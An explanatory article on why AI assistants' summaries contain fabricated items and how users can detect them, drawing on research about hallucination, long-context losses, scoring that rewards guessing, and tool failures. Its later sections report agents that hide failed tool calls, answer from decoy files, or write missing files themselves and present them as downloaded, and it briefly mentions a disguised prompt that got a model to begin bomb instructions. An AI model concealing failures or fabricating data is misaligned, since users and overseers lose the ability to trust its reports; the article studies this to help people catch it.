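# Fabricated Items in AI Summaries: Why They Occur and How Users Can Detect Them

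## What does it mean for a summary to match its source records?

AI assistants can summarize a large body of material, such as a week of emails, a folder of files or a table of customer complaints. They do this with a large language model, a program trained on a huge quantity of text to produce more text. Each thing a summary reports is an item, and each item should match at least one source record, meaning one unit of the underlying data, such as an email, a complaint or a table row. Some items match no record. Researchers call these hallucinations, their usual term for model output that the source or the facts do not support.

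In April 2026, Katherine Blunt reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google's assistant, Gemini, had given a user named Chad Olson several fabricated items ("AI Is Getting Smarter. Catching Its Mistakes Is Getting Harder."). Gemini's answers mentioned a family reunion planning session on Olson's calendar and emails from a "Priscilla" and a "Shirley". Google found that neither the senders nor an active account existed. Gemini had also wrongly confirmed a privacy breach. The answers confused Olson, but the items were plausible, and nothing in the wording showed that they were made up. Someone had to look for the emails to find out whether they existed.

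### The path from mailbox to summary

A language model relies on other software to open a mailbox. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the process. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool (such as a mail search or a file reader) and the terms to use. Other software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then makes another request or writes its answer. A model that works through several such steps before reporting to the user is called an agent. Its context window is everything it can take into account when it writes, including the user's question and the tool results. If a complaint is not in the context window, the model can include it in the summary only by guessing correctly.

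Records can drop out at every stage, and the assistant may never request them in the first place. Google tells Gemini users that in each new conversation they must ask explicitly for something from their own Gmail, Drive or other service. The connection also fails if certain account settings are off. Even when the connection works, Gemini cannot read images or comments in Gmail and Docs, so it would miss a customer complaint sent as a photograph of a cracked kettle with no text.

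A keyword search may miss relevant records. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, simulated the keyword search that coding agents run to find the file where a bug needs fixing. The search failed to return the right file in 221 of 500 programming tasks. In one of those cases, the file's path shared no word or part of a word with the bug report. Similarly, a search for "complaint" will miss a message that reads "my parcel never came".

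Long results arrive in parts. According to Google's *Method* page for Gmail's programming interface, which other software uses to read a mailbox, a search lists 100 messages by default and at most 500 per request. The list contains message identifiers, so the software has to fetch the text of each message separately. Tool makers add their own limits because long results use up the context window. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends splitting, filtering or cutting off any result that could grow large, and says that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, limits results to 25,000 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of one).

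An agent can usually ask for the next part of a long result, but it may not do so. Petrova and colleagues examined the logs of a program that sits between coding agents and services such as project trackers, and found no case in which an agent asked for the second part of an oversized result. Large results were common for one type of project record, where 37% of requests returned more than 8,000 tokens. The finding did not hold in two other collections of logs, so it describes some set-ups rather than agents in general.

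Text can also leave the context window after it enters. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* describes a feature that removes old tool results from a long conversation to make room. It also describes a way for the model to write a short script that calls several tools in a row, so that the intermediate results never enter the conversation. Both are sensible ways to save space, but a user who asks a follow-up question may get an answer from a model that doesn't have the complaints in its context.

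Finally, the model can miss some records even when all of them are in its context window. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) tested a system that picks out the concerns in letters from the public, which are much like the records in a complaints file. The longer the letter, the smaller the share of the relevant passages the system picked out. This may be because models lose track of details in long texts, but the study lists three other possible explanations, including that the human experts marked passages differently from the way the system did.

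These losses can make a summary incomplete without making any of its entries false. For example, an assistant that receives only 17 of 20 complaints can list just those 17. Why a model sometimes invents three more is a separate question.

### What can go wrong with an item

Suppose a shop manager asks an assistant to list the 20 complaints customers sent last week, one per line. The assistant returns 20 lines, and 17 of them match real complaints. The other three describe a torn coat lining, a rude courier and a discount code that did not work, none of which any customer wrote about. The list also omits three real complaints about a double charge, a cracked kettle and a refund that never arrived.

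The coat, the courier and the code are fabricated items because they correspond to no source record. The double charge, the kettle and the refund are omissions because the summary should have covered those records and did not. A substitution occurs when a fabricated item appears and a real one is left out, so the number of items still looks right. The term describes the finished list and does not imply that the model chose the coat over the kettle.

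A distortion misreports a real complaint. If a customer wrote that a delivery took 12 days and the summary line gives 21, anyone who goes back to the complaint will see the mistake at once. The torn coat has no complaint behind it, and the manager has to search the whole file to confirm that. The example contains no distortions, to keep the arithmetic simple, but real summaries do.

### Faithful and true

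A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, even when the source is wrong, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, a model answers Paris. That answer is factually accurate but unfaithful to the document, and *HalluLens* counts it as a hallucination.

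The same gap exists in the complaints file. The customer with the cracked kettle may have dropped it, but a faithful summary still reports the complaint, because the manager asked what customers wrote. The line about a coat with a torn lining is a fabricated item because nobody complained about one, even if a customer really has such a coat.

Not everyone wants strict faithfulness from every summary. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and accepted added information if it was true. For an article on the London mayoral race, for example, the journalist's own summary helpfully included the year, 2016, which the article did not mention. But over 90% of the additions made by the systems in the study were false. Those systems are long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence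 about current models. Whatever the current rate, the case for tolerating additions is weak when the summary is a list of complaints, because a model can't use background knowledge to work out that a twenty-first customer complained, as it can with the year of an election.

Maynez and colleagues also sorted unfaithful content by where it came from. Intrinsic errors misrepresent something in the source, while extrinsic errors add something the source doesn't contain. Most later work has kept these two terms. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a record that lists the Pickwick Hotel with a moderate price range. Saying that the hotel has a high price range is an intrinsic error because it contradicts the record. Saying that the hotel is in San Diego is an extrinsic error because the record gives no city, and it would still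 be one if the hotel were in San Diego.

By these definitions, changing 12 days to 21 is an intrinsic error, and the three invented complaints are extrinsic errors. The mention of San Diego is also an extrinsic error, but it appears in an otherwise real item, so "extrinsic" covers more than wholly fabricated items.

The terms have also changed meaning. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for anything that the input does not support. The torn coat is therefore an extrinsic error for Ji and colleagues but an intrinsic one in *HalluLens*. When two studies report rates under the same term, they may be counting different mistakes. The RAGTruth dataset, used in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), has the plainer labels "baseless information" and "evidence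 conflict", which are hard to confuse.

None of these labels cover omissions, which are half of the manager's problem. Maynez and colleagues asked annotators to mark the words in a summary that the article did not support, but an omitted complaint leaves no words to mark. A list of only the 17 real complaints would pass that test without an error, even though the three customers it left out would still be waiting for a reply.

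### Why the number of lines proves nothing

Two measures, used together, cover both halves. Precision is the share of reported items that are real. Recall is the share of real items that are reported. For the manager's list:

- precision = real complaints on the list ÷ lines on the list = 17 ÷ 20 = 85%
- recall = real complaints on the list ÷ complaints in the file = 17 ÷ 20 = 85%

The two figures are equal because the list has as many lines as the file has complaints, so both divisions have the same denominator. If the list had more or fewer lines, the figures would differ.

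| What the list contains | Lines | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 real complaints | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 17 real complaints, none invented | 17 | 100% | 85% |
| All 20 real complaints and 3 invented ones | 23 | 87% | 100% |
| 17 real complaints and 3 invented ones | 20 | 85% | 85% |
| 20 invented complaints | 20 | 0% | 0% |

A manager who knows there were 20 complaints and counts the lines will be suspicious of the lists with 17 and 23. The other three lists each have 20 lines, so they all pass, even though one of them is worthless. Counting only compares the number of lines with the number of complaints. The manager needs to know how many lines match real complaints, and the only way to find out is to check the lines against the complaints.

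In practice, the manager may not have the count of 20 to compare against. Google says that Gemini cannot count items in Gmail or Drive through its connection to those services, and that the total returned with a Gmail search through the programming interface is an estimate.

Models can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) tested how completely models pick out relevant facts from financial material in English, French and Greek. For the eight main models, precision in each language was between 88.5% and 100%, and recall was between 51.6% and 83.5%. Almost everything they picked was right, but in the worst case they missed nearly half of what they should have picked. Conversely, a system could get perfect recall by selecting every fact, including the irrelevant ones, so either measure alone can make a system look better than it is.

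Both figures also depend on what counts as a match. The system in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* sorted the public's concerns into categories, and scored about 50% for recall and 40% for precision against the experts' choices. Those scores are low partly because there were many categories, some easily confused. A concern put in a similar category counts as both a miss for the correct category and a false entry for the wrong one. Someone scoring the manager's list must likewise decide whether "21 days" matches a complaint about 12.

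*Padding to k* (2026) shows how misleading a correct count can be. The study asked eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to extract lists from texts. In some tests, the required format enforced a minimum of three or five entries, but the text contained fewer true items. The models returned exactly the minimum number in 71.8% of these cases, so the lists had the required length but none could be entirely correct. Across all tests with this format in which the text contained at least one true item, the models also left out 8.6% of the true items.

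## Why do models replace real items with invented ones?

An assistant can have all 20 complaints in its context window and still return a list with three invented ones. (Inventions that follow a failed search or an unopened file have other causes.) For a substitution to occur, the model must miss a real complaint and write something else instead of leaving the list short. Most of the research deals with only one of these failures, so any full account of a substitution is partly inference.

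### How a model writes a line

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability based on everything in the context window, including the words it has already written. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a model is listing customer complaints and has reached "18. A customer says that the". What comes next depends on the complaints in the context window, which the model can copy from, and on what it learned about complaints in training, where rude couriers and useless discount codes are common. If a record about a cracked kettle has a strong influence, the line continues with "kettle arrived cracked". If no record does, the model strings together likely tokens into a likely complaint. Nothing in the text shows whether a complaint was copied from a record or generated this way.

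Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes giving Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that newer ones have since replaced, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format. The model continued with "Pickleball". It had no information about Batkin, but the sentence called for a sport, so it supplied a plausible one.

A model also tends to finish a sentence once it has started. In another experiment in the same study, a disguised request tricked the model into starting instructions for a bomb. It kept listing ingredients until the end of the sentence, and only then refused. The experiment covered one prompt and one model, but a model may have just as much trouble stopping halfway through a line that opens with "A customer says".

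Models may also follow the usual structure of a text when they summarize. In *From Single to Multi* (2024), Belem, Maekawa and colleagues asked five models to summarize sets of news articles or conversations as bullet points. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to end with one or two "takeaway" bullets, although the task was to list specific points from the documents. The researchers suggest that the models may have been following the normal structure of a discussion or imitating the documents.

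Guessed text may leave traces inside the model. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a simple classifier to find unsupported content in summaries. One input measured how strongly a small model drew on the source at each step, compared with the words it had just written. The classifier worked reasonably well, so there is probably some difference to detect, but a manager who sees only the finished list cannot see it.

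### Losing a record in a long input

The best-known evidence that models use long inputs unevenly comes from *Lost in the Middle* by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023). They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. Models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst score was below the 56.1% it achieved when answering from memory, with no passages.

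Those models are now very old, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on nine newer ones in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They placed a school math problem in the middle or at the end of a long text and varied the material around it. When that material was 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 32 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end, and the other three recent releases scored at most four points lower. Without the worked solutions, all four recent models scored between 16 and 56 points lower in the middle.

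Newer models do better at this but still make mistakes. The test is also harder than the manager's task in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues hid the question itself among similar questions, and a model could fail by answering the wrong one. The manager's request is easy to find, and the model has to search the complaints instead, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues tested.

In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Shamay (2026) asked models to rate the relevance of real workplace emails, chats and meeting transcripts. With 10 items in the prompt, about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, Shamay found no penalty for items in the middle, although the experiment could have missed a small one. A more tentative test with 30 items suggested that a penalty does appear. Twenty complaints fall between the two, so these tests don't settle whether 20 are enough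 to cause trouble, and much depends on whether each complaint is two lines long or a thread of replies.

"Lost in the middle" is a common pattern, but it doesn't hold for every model and task. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a test of one model with 20 passages again found that position mattered, but when the passage with the answer came first, going from 10 passages to 30 made almost no difference. *MGAL* (2026), a set of long-document tests, found the lowest accuracy in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when the task was to fill in a missing sentence.

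Most of these tests need only one fact from the input. A complete list needs every record, so the model can miss an item in any part of the input it handles poorly. When Belem and colleagues raised the number of documents from two to 10, recall generally fell, while the share of unsupported bullets changed by no more than about five percentage points for most models. Recall fell because the models wrote too few bullets for the amount of material. A long input can therefore explain why the summary left out the kettle, but not why it added a coat.

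### Mixing up similar records

A model can also take a real detail from the wrong record. Zhang and colleagues checked the wrong answers that their first five models gave. When the problem was in the middle of the input, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some models may have solved a neighboring problem by mistake, and others may have copied its solution.

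Summaries of customer complaints are prone to this kind of error because the complaints concern the same shop and often the same few products. If one customer received a cracked kettle and another a lamp that came late, a model might report that a lamp arrived cracked. The lamp and the crack are both in the file, but no customer complained of a cracked lamp. Someone checking the summary could call this a distortion of the lamp complaint or a fabricated item, depending on how strict a match they require.

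Merging occurs in real summaries and is often harmless. Belem and colleagues checked more than 700 bullets by hand and found some that their automatic grader had wrongly marked as unsupported. Most of those combined two points from the documents. Merging is a less convincing explanation for the torn coat lining, since none of the real complaints was about that.

### Requests that assume there is something to find

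When a model misses a record, the wording of the request affects how it handles the gap. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The question called for an expansion of the letters, and each chatbot supplied one without asking for context or saying that it didn't know.

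The same thing happens when models are given documents to summarize. Belem and colleagues built 250 examples that asked for a summary of a topic related to the documents' theme but not discussed in them. They instructed the models to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a summary anyway in about 79% of cases and GPT-4o in 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining to write one in about 71% of the news examples. Models were also less likely to decline when they were given more documents.

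A manager could cause the same problem by asking for "the complaints about our new app" in a week when there were none. Permission to answer "none" was not enough to stop the tested models, all from 2024 or earlier, from summarizing absent topics. But they did not necessarily invent the contents, because the test counted every summary as a failure, including any that presented real but irrelevant material as relevant.

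Outright invention was rare when Belem and colleagues examined ordinary summaries of two news articles, accounting for at most 9% of any model's errors. Far more often, a bullet was off topic, repeated another bullet or was too general to be useful. So a model that has the data and a loose request usually makes these errors rather than inventing items. Asking for a fixed number of lines makes the request much stricter.

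### Fixed formats and requested counts

Some formats leave no obvious place for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month in figures, and only if it knew. The format had room only for a date, and although the model could have declined, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

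Requiring a number of entries has a similar effect. In *Padding to k*, models filled their lists up to the minimum. Belem and colleagues deliberately left the number of bullets open, and their models tended to write too few. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and texts, but it suggests that a model that misses some records will write a short list unless it has to reach a set number, in which case it will pad the list.

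The manager's request for "all 20" is a weaker constraint than the rule in *Padding to k*, where the format enforced the minimum. A model can disregard a number in a request and reply that it found only 17. Training has a lot to do with why it might not.

### Why training leaves errors behind

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Errors in that collection will cause some errors in the output, but Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that a model would make mistakes even if every sentence in the collection were correct.

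They compare writing a correct statement with recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors drawn at random, and the task is to say which are which. Any language model can take this test. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The model's rate of errors when it writes then has a lower limit:

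error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total probability that its training text gives to them. Both terms are small for a fact such as a birthday, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one and pretraining pushes δ toward zero.

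The factor of two comes from how the test works. The test wrongly counts a false statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model writes these misjudged statements more than twice as often as they appear in the test. The test can also wrongly reject valid statements because their probability is too low. When δ is small, the model gives statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training text does. Valid statements can account for only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to errors.

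A model should make few spelling errors, because spelling has patterns it can learn, but many errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Last week's complaints were not in the training text, so an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, would fit them poorly. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, that version covers text written without a prompt and defines a fact as something that belongs to the distribution the training documents come from. Under that definition, a faithful line about the cracked kettle could count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper adds prompts, so whether a line is valid can depend on the complaints supplied with the request.

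But a model can learn to copy from a prompt, whereas a stranger's birthday follows no pattern it could learn. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect invented complaints when the model uses the records well. It becomes more relevant when a record doesn't influence the answer. The eighteenth complaint is then much like an unknown birthday, because many answers are plausible and the model has no way to tell which is right.

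### Why guessing scores better than admitting a gap

Later stages of training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being right.

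Now suppose a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score of a guess becomes p − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The model's confidence must therefore be above 50% for a one-point penalty and above 75% for a three-point penalty.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
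| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same calculation applies to a list. Suppose the model has 17 real complaints and fills the other three lines with guesses, each with a 5% chance of matching a real complaint. Guessing raises its expected score from 17 to 17.15 if there is no penalty, but lowers it to 14.3 if each wrong guess loses a point. The manager would surely prefer the penalty, because an invented complaint about a rude courier may lead them to apologize to a customer for something the courier didn't do.

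Tests that reward guessing are common. Of 10 popular ones that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong because it answered nearly all of them, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

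Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring method affects whether a safeguard against errors appears worthwhile. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a one-point penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore drop the safeguard, while one who also counted errors would keep it.

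Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did so, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three or nine points, worse than if they had answered nothing. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake evidently doesn't stop it from guessing too often.

Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the incentive to guess applies to any model, including one with a search tool or a set of documents, because a guess still scores better than abstaining when the search doesn't produce a confident answer. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of that paper for general readers, adds that some questions have no available answer, however good the search. It also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

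The reply is sound but limited, and much of the objection still applies to summaries. The model is given all 20 complaints, so the incentive to guess matters only for those it misses. The experiment shows which scoring rule would favor a safeguard, but it did not test whether a model trained on accuracy invents items more often than one trained with penalties. Developers' choice of tests plausibly shapes how models behave, but the size of the effect on a list of complaints is unknown.

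### What happens inside a model that guesses

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows more directly how a model comes to answer when it shouldn't. The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity inside the model that they can match to a concept. When they asked about Michael Batkin in the chat format, the model no longer answered "Pickleball" but apologized and said that it could not find a record of him.

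A group of "can't answer" features produced that apology. They seem to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress them, and the model answers. To test this account, the researchers artificially strengthened the known-answer features while the model processed the Batkin question, and it named a seemingly random sport.

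This system can fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, even though it did not have the answer. These features inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-name and known-answer features strongly enough, the model eventually declined to answer.

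The researchers say they have found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be very strong to have an effect, and strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan.

The result also concerns facts that a model recalls from training. A summary depends on text in the context window, and the processes that copy from it may be quite different. The gap between recognizing a subject and having the particular answer might still carry over to summaries. A list of complaints is very familiar, and by line 18 the model has already written 17 of them. That familiarity could lead the model to write the next line without drawing on a record. This is only an analogy, since the experiments with names did not involve lists or summaries.

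### From 17 complaints to 20 lines

The manager asks the assistant to "list all 20 complaints, one per line". All 20 are in the context window, but three of them (the double charge, the cracked kettle and the missing refund) have too little influence on what the model writes. They may have been in the middle of a long batch, or they may have been too similar to other complaints.

After 17 correct lines in a numbered list that is supposed to have 20, the most likely next token is "18", and a complaint normally follows it. The model could still use one of the records it missed, repeat an earlier complaint in different words, or stop and explain that it found only 17. It could also write a typical complaint for this kind of shop, such as one about a torn coat lining. If it does that three times, the list has 20 lines, but three of them are invented complaints in place of real ones.

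The model can also invent items before it leaves real ones out. If it writes the invented complaints about the coat, the courier and the discount code at lines 6, 9 and 13, it can reach line 20 with three real complaints still to report, and stop because it has the number it was asked for. Belem and colleagues found that accuracy generally declined toward the end of a list, after the first few bullets, which better fits the earlier explanation, that the model invents complaints to reach the requested count. Nobody can tell from a single finished list which of the two happened.

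If the manager had asked simply for "the complaints", the same model would have been less likely to invent complaints to fill the gap. It might have returned just the 17 it retained, though the customer with the cracked kettle would still be missing from the list.

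## What do assistants report when the data never reached them?

In the manager's list, 17 of the 20 lines were correct because the assistant had access to the complaints. Now suppose the file never finishes uploading and the manager doesn't notice. The assistant may reply that it can't find an attachment, or it may return 20 invented complaints about late parcels, faulty zippers and rude couriers. That list would be the right length and look much like the mostly correct one.

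### What the model receives

A model can detect a failure only from its context window. A clear error message may appear there, but many failures leave little or no trace.

| What went wrong | What the model may receive |
|---|---|
| The upload failed | The manager's request, which mentions an attached file, but no file |
| The file is a scan with no readable text | A successful result that contains no text |
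| The software cut off a long file | The first 12 complaints, perhaps with no notice that there were more |
| The search looked in the wrong folder | A successful result with no matches |
| Someone cancelled the tool call | An error message, a short notice or no result at all |

An empty search result is especially hard to interpret because a faulty search can return nothing, and so does a correct search in a week without complaints. If customers made 20 complaints last week and the model replies that no customers complained, it has omitted all 20 without inventing any.

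The request mentions a shop, complaints and 20 lines, which gives a model most of what it needs to write a convincing list of typical complaints. The model could still point out that it has no file, but scoring rules that reward guessing may have trained it not to.

OpenAI tested this by removing images and then asking its models questions about them. Its earlier model o3 answered anyway 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, according to the 2025 GPT-5 system card (the company's account of how it tested the model). Newer models have replaced both, but the gap shows that developers can greatly reduce this kind of error.

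### Failures that look like success

An explicit error message can make a large difference to what an assistant reports, at least when the task is a single lookup. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests, each for one exact value from a fictional company system, such as a bank balance or a stock level. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value, even on retries. The main analysis covers the 688 requests for values that the tool was supposed to provide.

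The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it declined to give one for a false reason, such as that the assistant had no access to account balances. With a prompt like those businesses use, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, and nearly all of these gave a value. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status shown to the model | Dishonest responses |
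|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 0% |
| A notice that the call ran out of time | Error | 0% |
| A result that broke off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| Data without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable information | Success | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | Success | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |

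The highest figures exaggerate the danger to a reader because they count responses that repeated "[REDACTED]" as if it were the balance, as well as those that invented a balance. A manager would notice a complaint that read "[REDACTED]" but not one about an imaginary coat. The 8.1% rate for empty results is closer to the risk the manager faces, although it can include responses that treated missing data as zero or "none".

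The wording of the responses gave users almost no help. Only one of the 5,111 responses presented a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

Sethi and colleagues then changed the prompt so that the model had to write a retrieval status of OK or FAILED before answering, and they listed the kinds of result that counted as a failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Another version told the model to check the result but gave it no set way to report a failure, and the rate fell only to 6.5%. Including a place to report failure in the required answer seems to help.

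The status line was less effective with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. With the prompt from one of them, CrewAI, it reduced the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on the held-back part of the test. The researchers also found that none of the standard prompts from nine frameworks included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

Every request in the test ended in failure, so the results can't show how often the status line would lead a model to reject good data. Most of the results also come from one 2025 model. The researchers suggest having the software turn silent failures into explicit errors before the model receives them, which would not depend on the model's judgment. They have not tested this, but the two zeros in the table are a good reason to try it.

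### Tools the model never calls

Sethi and colleagues forced the model to call the tool. An assistant normally decides for itself whether to call a tool, and if it never searches the mailbox, there is no failed search to report.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often this happens. It has 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that require a tool. Each tool returns a value that differs from the one a model probably learned in training, so an answer from memory is easy to spot. Another 250 tasks offer the same tools but don't require them.

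Grok-4.3, the best of 19 models, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3% of tasks that needed a tool. Most failures came before any data arrived. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 28.5% of tasks ended without a valid tool call. Once models had a result, they added invented details in at most 2.4% of tasks. Seventeen of the models ignored the result in at most 5.5% of tasks, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in 30.4%.

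A missing tool call doesn't always lead to an invented answer, because the category also includes attempted calls in the wrong format, whatever the model wrote afterwards. Even so, a confident answer about a mailbox is weak evidence that the assistant opened it.

How often models ignore a tool's result also depends on the subject. Excluding the two Llama models, Soni's poster on the same test reports a median rate of 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni attributes the high finance rate to stock prices and similar numbers, for which a model already has a plausible value that competes with the tool's. The rates come from an automatic rule that can mistake a paraphrase for an ignored result, so the difference between fields is more informative than the exact figures.

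No model could have learned last week's complaints in training, so no model has a remembered list to report instead of the real one. Models do have strong expectations about what customers complain about, but *ToolFailBench* did not test whether general expectations compete with a result in the same way as a remembered number.

### Hidden failures in longer tasks

An agent that works through several steps has more chances to fail and to leave the failure out of its report. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that involved reading, searching for or downloading files, and obstructed every task in one of five ways. They were looking for "upward deception", which they named after the way employees hide bad news from their superiors.

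Their definition compares the agent's final report with the record of its actions:

Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(record of actions, goal)

Here Φ is 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. The inequality therefore holds only when the report implies success and the record shows failure. Suppose an assistant returns a list of 20 complaints, but the tool log shows that the file never opened. The report scores 1 and the record scores 0, but the manager normally sees only the report.

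The researchers used GPT-5 to judge the final responses. An agent that guessed or made up data still counted as honest if it disclosed this.

| Obstruction | What the researchers counted | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader did not work | Answers that did not report the failure | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-K2) |
| The file did not contain the necessary information | Answers that did not report the gap | 55% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90% (Kimi-K2) |
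| The right file would not open, but a similar one would | Undisclosed answers from the similar file | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| The agent had no download tool | Reports that did not mention the failed download | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |
| The file to download did not exist | Reports that did not mention the failed download | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

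No model was reliable across all five. Llama 3.1 405B almost never used the similar file without saying so, but it nearly always failed to mention a missing download tool.

A summary based on a similar file, or decoy, can pass a check that would expose invented text. Suppose the manager asks for a summary of the final complaints file, but the agent can open only an early draft. Every line of the summary might match a record in the draft, so a colleague who compared the two would find nothing wrong, even if the final file contained different complaints.

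Some agents went further and wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name, and analyzed it as if they had downloaded it. The rate ranged from 5% to 42.5% when there was no download tool, and from 0% (GPT-5) to 70% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) when the file did not exist. GPT-5 also often created a file, but it avoided a worse score by stating that the contents were synthetic.

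A casual check would not expose an undisclosed file of this kind. A manager who opened it to verify a complaint about a torn coat would find the complaint there, because the agent had written both the summary and its source.

All these rates come from tasks that were impossible to complete as requested. They measure what 2025 models did after a failure, not how often uploads or file readers fail in everyday use.

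### Why an error message was not always enough

The broken tools in this experiment often returned error messages, yet most models usually failed to report the problem. This seems to conflict with the 0% rate of dishonest responses that Sethi and colleagues found after explicit errors. The agent framework can explain only part of the difference. Guo and colleagues used smolagents, but Sethi and colleagues still found no dishonest responses after a server error or a timeout when they tested its standard prompt.

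The tasks were quite different, however. Sethi and colleagues asked for one arbitrary value and accepted an ordinary sentence in reply. Guo and colleagues set many tasks that required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from several options, which makes guessing easy. Their agents also took more steps, and the researchers suggest that an agent may treat an error at one step as minor and carry on. The two studies used mostly different models as well.

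Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three of the models that had concealed failures most often. The share of answers that did not report the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A strict format makes unreported failures more common, but around half or more of the failures still went unreported without one.

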